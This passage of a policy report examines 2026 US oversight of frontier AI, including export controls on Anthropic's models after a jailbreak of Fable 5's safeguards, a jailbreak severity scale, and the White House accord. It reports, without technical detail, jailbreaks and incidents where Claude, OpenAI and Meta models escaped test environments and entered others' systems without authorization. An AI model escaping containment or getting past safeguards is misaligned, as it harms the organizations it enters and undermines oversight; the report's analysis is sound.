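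The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are private or university-run institutions that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal use after an outside assessment.

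These centers would be independent of the developers but less so of the government, because the Pentagon sponsors several of them and the NSA is part of it. A laboratory might readily report that a test was badly designed but be more hesitant to tell its sponsor that the whole threshold was in the wrong place. Even so, a second team that reruns the tests would catch many ordinary errors. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money. Unless the assessors checked the benchmark in advance, their work would also take up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days.

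Its second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The criteria would depend on an organization's function, so a water utility, for example, could see whether it qualified and apply. This would be easier to adopt than outside assessment because it would not require revealing anything about the benchmark. The government could publish the conditions for early access and still keep the partners' names secret. Keeping the names secret would protect the developers' customer lists and avoid giving attackers a list of organizations that hold a powerful hacking tool.

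## The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. No court ruled on whether the law allowed this.

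### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved its release. Within three days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter personally with the White House.

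The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a license for a specified export. Anthropic would need a license to send either model abroad or to give access to anyone, including its own employees, who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented a customer suing over the letter.

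The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained it and published it on June 16. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline, became available to the public again on July 1.

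Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first. That makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who was using it, since a power company defending its own network is an unlikely attacker. But Commerce could not approve Fable 5's users one by one, so it had to decide whether the model's safeguards were good enough for anyone to use it.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

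BIS runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick relied on one provision from each, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license for a specified export of any item the regulations cover. BIS can do so only if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It can impose the requirement by private letter, with immediate effect and without public comment. BIS had earlier used such "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

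The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Neither provision fits the letter well. Section 744.22 allows fast action, but it concerns military intelligence in particular countries. Lutnick's letter also covered a programmer in Canada and a bank in London. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but the firm knows of no precedent for using that worry to justify a license requirement for every foreign person.

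Section 4817 is not limited to military intelligence, but it may require more procedure. In a letter, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said § 4817(b)(2)(B) required and, if not, what authority he had to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Commerce may have cited both provisions because neither clearly supports an immediate, worldwide control.

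A reasonable argument for the worldwide scope is that a Russian intelligence officer could open an account through a company in another country, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check. Limiting the ban to Russians would have done little to stop him. But the same argument applies to almost any American online service a foreign spy might find useful.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

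Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if a company lets a French engineer in San Francisco open a file containing a controlled model's weights, it has in effect exported them to France.

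Most people who used Fable 5 never had access to its weights. To restrict these users, the Commerce Department had to treat the model as controlled technology and each use of it as a release of that technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second step "a considerable stretch". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that merely having potential access does not either. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, provided the user received no underlying technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and the industry relied on them. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests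 that BIS did not clearly have that power already.

Commerce's best argument, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that export controls might cover Fable 5's answers. The regulations define technology as information required for the development, production or use of an item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building one, those instructions might be controlled technology, and the user would plainly have received them. This argument avoids the question of whether using a model releases the model.

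But the theory covers only dangerous answers, so it doesn't explain why a Canadian needed a license to use Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as tidying up a spreadsheet. Commerce could justify a complete ban only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and whether they were was in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the two models as the controlled items, and did not identify any dangerous answers or any controlled product that the models would help someone make.

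Commerce could also have argued that access lets a rival copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this. However, deemed-export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of the source code from it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues by analogy that access to a model should not count as a controlled release merely because distillation is possible.

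The comparison is good but not decisive. Distillation can transfer some of a model's capabilities, which Commerce says it wants to keep from foreign militaries. A court might accept that as a reason to treat the two differently, but Commerce would be asking the court to set aside BIS's own published advice.

Commerce had a solid case for controlling foreign employees' access to the weights, an arguable one for controlling working exploit code, and a weak one for controlling everything else Fable 5 did. The control with the strongest case was also the least useful because, as Rozenshtein points out, barring Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models could have kept out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick exempted those employees from the Mythos 5 controls on June 26, before he restored access for any ordinary users.

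Other legal routes had problems too. The unenforced Biden-era control on model weights would not have covered customers who never received the weights. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most US sanctions, covers some cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a temporary category, ECCN 0Y521, once it had identified the technical features that made a model a concern. Other developers could then check their own models against those features.

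### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The only known court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It has developers in Canada who used Anthropic's models. On June 23 it sued in the federal district court in Washington, asking a judge to set aside Lutnick's directive.

Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, because letting someone use a model does not release the model's technology. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's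 chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

Anthropic did not join the suit. It thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter, and its technical staff were meeting officials almost every day. Cooperating was probably the fastest way to get its models back, but it left the legal argument to a small customer that had less at stake and knew less about the evidence.

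Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce therefore never had to defend its theory before a judge. It can send the same kind of letter to another developer, and neither side would have a ruling to cite.

### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find several vulnerabilities and write one exploit demonstration. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered.

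Rozenshtein summarizes the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

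These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because code that exploits a minor flaw could loosely count as a cyber weapon. The important security question is whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Only Anthropic has published evidence on this, reporting that weaker models could do the same work. A security researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings also thought them harmless. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes her as saying that Amazon's researchers had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

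Whether that should have settled the question depends on what the government was trying to prevent. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible rules. Officials could restrict a model only if it materially expands what an adversary could already do, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if other models share it. Hoefer thinks the second rule is more defensible than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and officials who wait for proof that it is new may act too late.

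But neither rule explains why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models. If only new capabilities count, Anthropic's comparison was a strong reason not to restrict Fable 5. If any sensitive capability counts, Commerce had equal reason to restrict GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

Officials might have feared that the same bypass would produce much more dangerous results on a harder target. Anthropic considers Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5, better than any other model and all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That possible danger is the best security reason for a short suspension while experts checked. Anthropic later wrote that the technique had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it did not publish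 tests on harder targets.

Hoefer mentions another possible motive, a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might try to distill it. This would fit the letter's concern with military intelligence better than the Amazon report does, and would help explain why Commerce restricted Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. However, Anthropic said nobody in the government had raised the issue.

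### The government's own assessment

Anthropic says the government's own testers at CAISI praised both Fable 5's original safeguards and the improved ones. If that is accurate, the government's experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the shutdown. But strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability, and the testers may not have reached that view until after June 12.

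In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the independent nonprofit FAR.AI reported that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its tests, while it broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Anthropic had added the new safeguards by then, so the result doesn't show how well Fable 5 was protected in June.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the decision at a budget hearing before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to say whether Jassy had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI.

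Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with CAISI's reported praise for the safeguards. The two could both make sense if CAISI found the underlying model so good at hacking that even a small chance of a serious bypass was too great a risk, however strong the safeguards were. But Kessler did not cite any such finding in the testimony S&P Global reported, and Transformer had found little sign that CAISI's tests influenced the decision.

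He also said that BIS had not needed other departments to review the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export license applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. BIS can therefore create a new license requirement with less review than an application under an existing requirement normally gets.

This makes some sense in an emergency, since a dangerous model could do harm while four departments consulted each other. It is a weaker justification for an order that stayed in force for 18 days. Commerce could have brought in the other departments after the shutdown and explained its conclusion publicly, at least in general terms.

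The House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked for much of the missing evidence. They asked which tests supported the finding about military intelligence, who had run them, and whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard. They also asked whether anyone had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem first. Sacks's account suggests that officials asked for a fix, but Reuters reported that they first contacted the company about the matter on the day of the letter. If so, Anthropic had at most a few hours to respond.

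Kessler's testimony did not make the process more predictable. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected the government to write more rules for frontier models, but said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He also warned that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if developers did not follow the route in Executive Order 14409, even though that route is supposed to be voluntary.

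### The terms of release

In both of his later letters, Lutnick justified the relief by referring to "diversion risks". In export law, diversion means that an item reaches someone who is not supposed to have it. On June 26 he wrote that safeguards were good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew all the controls after BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

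The word "now" implies that the risk had fallen. But Anthropic was about to offer Fable 5 worldwide again and had not announced a way to check users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what the company had changed to keep foreign nationals from using the model. The known changes concerned Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic's cooperation with the government. Commerce seems to have lifted the controls because of the model's safeguards and the company's promises, even though the official reason was about who might get the model.

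Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. As a result of the new classifier, Fable 5 would also refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. A user could therefore still get much the same answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. Anthropic maintains that the answer was never dangerous. If that is right, rerouting the request makes more sense, but the new classifier did more to reassure the government than to hinder attackers.

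Lutnick's final letter also listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic went into more detail:

- It would give the government earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to assist the testers.
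- It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It would provide computing power for government testing, and set up teams to work on shared research priorities.
- It would work toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick kept the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", but he did not define either condition. Spencer Fane points out that the letter provided no notice, hearing or appeal if he brought back the requirement, and no standard for other developers to follow. The firm had argued Legion's side, but its description of these gaps is consistent with the parts of the letter it quotes.

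The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after export controls no longer required a license for it. On June 30, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on restoring access for more partners, including some abroad, in Project Glasswing, its program for cyber defenders.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

On June 30 Anthropic outlined the four criteria it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging jailbreaks. In early July it published a fuller draft with five levels of "Cyber Jailbreak Severity", from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intended each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

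Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. If the score is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy it is to use.

Breadth is how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

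Ease of weaponization measures how little work it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Unlike capability gain, which concerns skill at hacking, it concerns skill with AI models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level hacking work but takes weeks of clever prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A method that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person is keeping confidential, gets zero.

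Evaluators add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software or has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it.

The power to raise the level is necessary because adding up the scores can mislead. A secret, difficult technique that gives experts dangerous help with one target could score 4 for capability gain and zero on everything else. A mediocre technique could also total 4 by scoring 1 on each criterion, but most defenders would worry more about the first technique.

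The draft also shows how the same output can become less severe over time. In its example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. It also grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of use, with four scores from 0 to 3, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The Forum is taking comments until December 21.

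### Scoring the Amazon jailbreak

The July draft came out after the shutdown, so Commerce could not have used it. But applying the draft to what is publicly known about the Amazon finding shows what the disagreement was about.

| Criterion | Likely score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right | Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration |
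| Breadth | Probably above zero | The technique led Fable 5 to more than one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Unknown | Neither side has said how much skill or how many attempts it took |
| Discoverability | Probably low in June | The researchers' report reached the government without the method becoming public |

On Anthropic's evidence, the capability score in the first row is zero, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores. If officials had evidence that the technique gave attackers even a little new help, the capability score would rise above zero and all four criteria would count. The dispute therefore depends on the capability score, which Anthropic measured for its own product on a scale it drafted.

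Outside researchers have complained about this kind of arrangement. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave writes that developers listen to people who report jailbreaks but dispute how severe they are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he has seen the process firsthand. A shared scale would make these disputes clearer, but the score would not settle much unless someone other than the developer ran the comparison with weaker models.

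Officials would also need to decide which scores justify action. Anthropic has said that it will start putting preliminary defenses in place as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, but its draft does not suggest a level at which a government should restrict a model. Adopting the scale would therefore not prevent Commerce from sending an "is informed" letter over a jailbreak rated CJS-0.

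## Government requests and company pledges since June 2026

Within two weeks of the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. In September six companies signed a pledge to police themselves. In December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in widely used encryption, which the companies had already reported privately to the government. Officials are not known to have issued a binding order in any of these three cases, and they have not said how capable a model must be before they step in.

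### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before releasing it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. On June 24, Altman told staff that the government wanted the model released to a small group first, The Information reported. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. Executive Order 14409, then three weeks old, gave neither office the power to approve a release.

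The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which suggests that OpenAI picked them and told officials. But Altman wrote in a memo to staff, quoted by The Decoder, that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The government later withheld from Protect Democracy 28 messages about trusted partners, the first of them from June 25. These messages support Altman's version.

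Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. The company had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and others who needed them. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release while officials worked out a repeatable process. According to Tom's Hardware, a source said Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval.

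The only published threshold in the case was OpenAI's own. The company judged that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack by itself. On ExploitBench, however, it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Mythos Preview had alarmed the administration in April, so officials had an understandable reason to want to examine Sol more closely.

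OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, roughly equivalent to running a thousand Nvidia A100 chips for a month. The effort was serious, but it is not evidence of what the government wanted to see.

### The clearance in July

A person familiar with the matter told Axios on July 7 that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 publicly. By then, CAISI had done further testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began.

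The source did not say which abilities CAISI tested, what it found or what result would have held back the model's release. CAISI had been told not to publish its assessments. OpenAI had planned from the start to release the model widely within weeks, so the tests may have led to real changes or only taken place during a wait that was already planned.

A White House official rejected this description, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This is probably right as a matter of law, since the order disclaims licensing, but it is much harder to reconcile with officials clearing individual customers.

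### Reviews of later models

Officials kept clearing early users after GPT-5.6 became public. The last of the 28 withheld messages is dated September 17, ten weeks after the release. Some of the messages may concern Mythos 5, which Anthropic was still opening to more partners over the summer, and others may concern newer models.

VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

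This is the strongest public evidence that the reviews continued, but it is weak. VandeHei did not name the models, date the decisions or explain them. His count could include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government forced off the market, so there may be fewer unknown cases than it implies. His report also doesn't establish whether any particular release since July, including those of November 2026, went through the same review as GPT-5.6. If the NSA did reject a model outright, the White House's claim that companies alone decide on releases was wrong in at least that case.

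### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a short document better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, some industry leaders had been suggesting that developers slow down or risk losing control of the technology. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign the accord.

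Each company promised four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
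3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. These incidents all occurred during the companies' own testing. The accord applies from training onward, so it is better suited to this danger than the 30-day review in Executive Order 14409.

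Under the four layers, a company has to monitor whether its model could help with a chemical weapon, but the accord sets no capability threshold at which the company must stop training or delay a release. The auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the four layers don't require the company to send them to the government or report anything to the public.

The accord states no penalty either. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord to the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023. The law firm also warns that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns,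 since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

The outside audit is the most valuable of the four promises, but its value depends on details that the accord leaves open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore honestly approve a filter that catches only the crudest requests for malware, if that is all the company meant it to catch.

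The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more optimistic. The libertarian think tank likes that companies can choose their auditors without the government having to license them, and that the commitments can change as the technology does. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a company that broke its commitments, because they were made in public. That could work for a flagrant breach, such as never hiring an auditor. But it would be difficult to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", a word the accord leaves undefined, and this kind of enforcement would not apply to a new developer that never signed.

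### The deadlines of December 3

Administration officials met representatives of the six companies on December 3 and agreed on dates, CNA reported from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
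| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. Anyone can ask a company on January 1 whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would suggest that it has not. Outsiders will find it harder to judge the quality of the standards unless the companies publish them. The auditors may also start work up to a month before the minimum standards exist, so their early findings could be mostly about what is missing, which would still be useful if the companies listened.

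### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced on October 4 that a new group, the Super Intelligence Force, would coordinate federal policy on AI. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Trump told them to consult AI companies, critical infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

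VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" contributed to the choice of Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. Ferguson's position gives the accord a little more weight, because he runs the agency most likely to enforce it. Michael wrote the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic and now helps lead a group that works with the company on safety. None of the leaders are from the Commerce Department, even though CAISI is part of that department.

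The force is supposed to coordinate and report, and Trump did not announce any power for it to approve or block models. Its report could propose the public threshold that the other arrangements lack. But the force's stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and its assignment is broad enough that the report could be a general survey instead. The report is due a day after the companies' deadline for putting their minimum standards in place, so the force will have almost no experience of the accord's controls to draw on.

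### Weaknesses in encryption

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses, or shortcuts for reversing such calculations, while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

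The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Three days before their announcement, the NSA and two other agencies had revealed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks that same day to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to such encryption, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027.

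Outsiders can't check the mathematics, but the companies vouch for it, and so does Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes him as calling the discovery new and valid.

According to VandeHei, private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making progress much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. Heise describes a more limited request that let small, tightly defined teams continue in close coordination with the NSA.

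It is unclear whether every company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. In an apparent disagreement with the NSA, they also defended continued testing, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

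None of these accounts identifies a law that would have forced the companies to pause. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to submit models before release and gives nobody control over research inside a company. The agencies' statement cites another June order, Executive Order 14412, but describes it as a way to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. Export controls might have let Commerce keep the findings from foreign researchers, but they are a doubtful basis for stopping American mathematicians from doing the research in the United States. On the public evidence, the NSA could rely only on persuasion and the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

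The companies also had their own reasons to be careful. They use the same internet as everyone else, and a leak would have badly damaged their reputations. Their cooperation is therefore only weak evidence that the government pressured them.

### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

Informal cooperation is fast, whereas the Biden administration's reporting rule never took effect. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6's broad release by about two weeks, and some 20 companies could use the model in the meantime, while the export controls cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. A public proceeding on the encryption findings could have alerted attackers before anyone had prepared a defense. Although VandeHei describes a secret regime, he calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

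The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues the opposite in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do, because the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In its view, the export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to any company that might refuse a request.

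According to David Sacks, Commerce restricted Fable 5 after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw it. The head of BIS later warned of "tools" for developers who did not follow the voluntary route. OpenAI knew about the export controls when it agreed to the limited preview two weeks later. It may well have agreed without them, but its executives could not have been sure that refusing was safe.

The term "licensing" describes the handling of GPT-5.6 much better than it describes the accord, under which the government approves nothing. But a proper license process would have protected OpenAI better, because applicants can usually read the criteria, get a written decision and appeal it. OpenAI had to negotiate without a published standard, and the White House then denied having made a decision.

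Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other, or holding back a rival of a company the president's family had invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders could not easily find out because the government has refused to release the names of the trusted partners.

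The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress may need to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. The Cato Institute, which is far more wary of regulation, also worries about the lack of limits on the government. It asks whether a company that passes its audit would be safe from legal action, and whether one that fails could face export controls like those on Fable 5.

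## Published testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes the kind of test results that US officials have mostly kept private since June 2026. On December 1 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every attempt they completed. It gave the running times and costs, and listed the ways the network was easier to attack than a real one. AISI cannot stop a release and has not published a score at which it would consider a model too dangerous.

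### Voluntary access

The British government set up the institute (AISI) in 2023 and runs it through its technology department. OpenAI lets AISI test models under a voluntary agreement, which it describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI also works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

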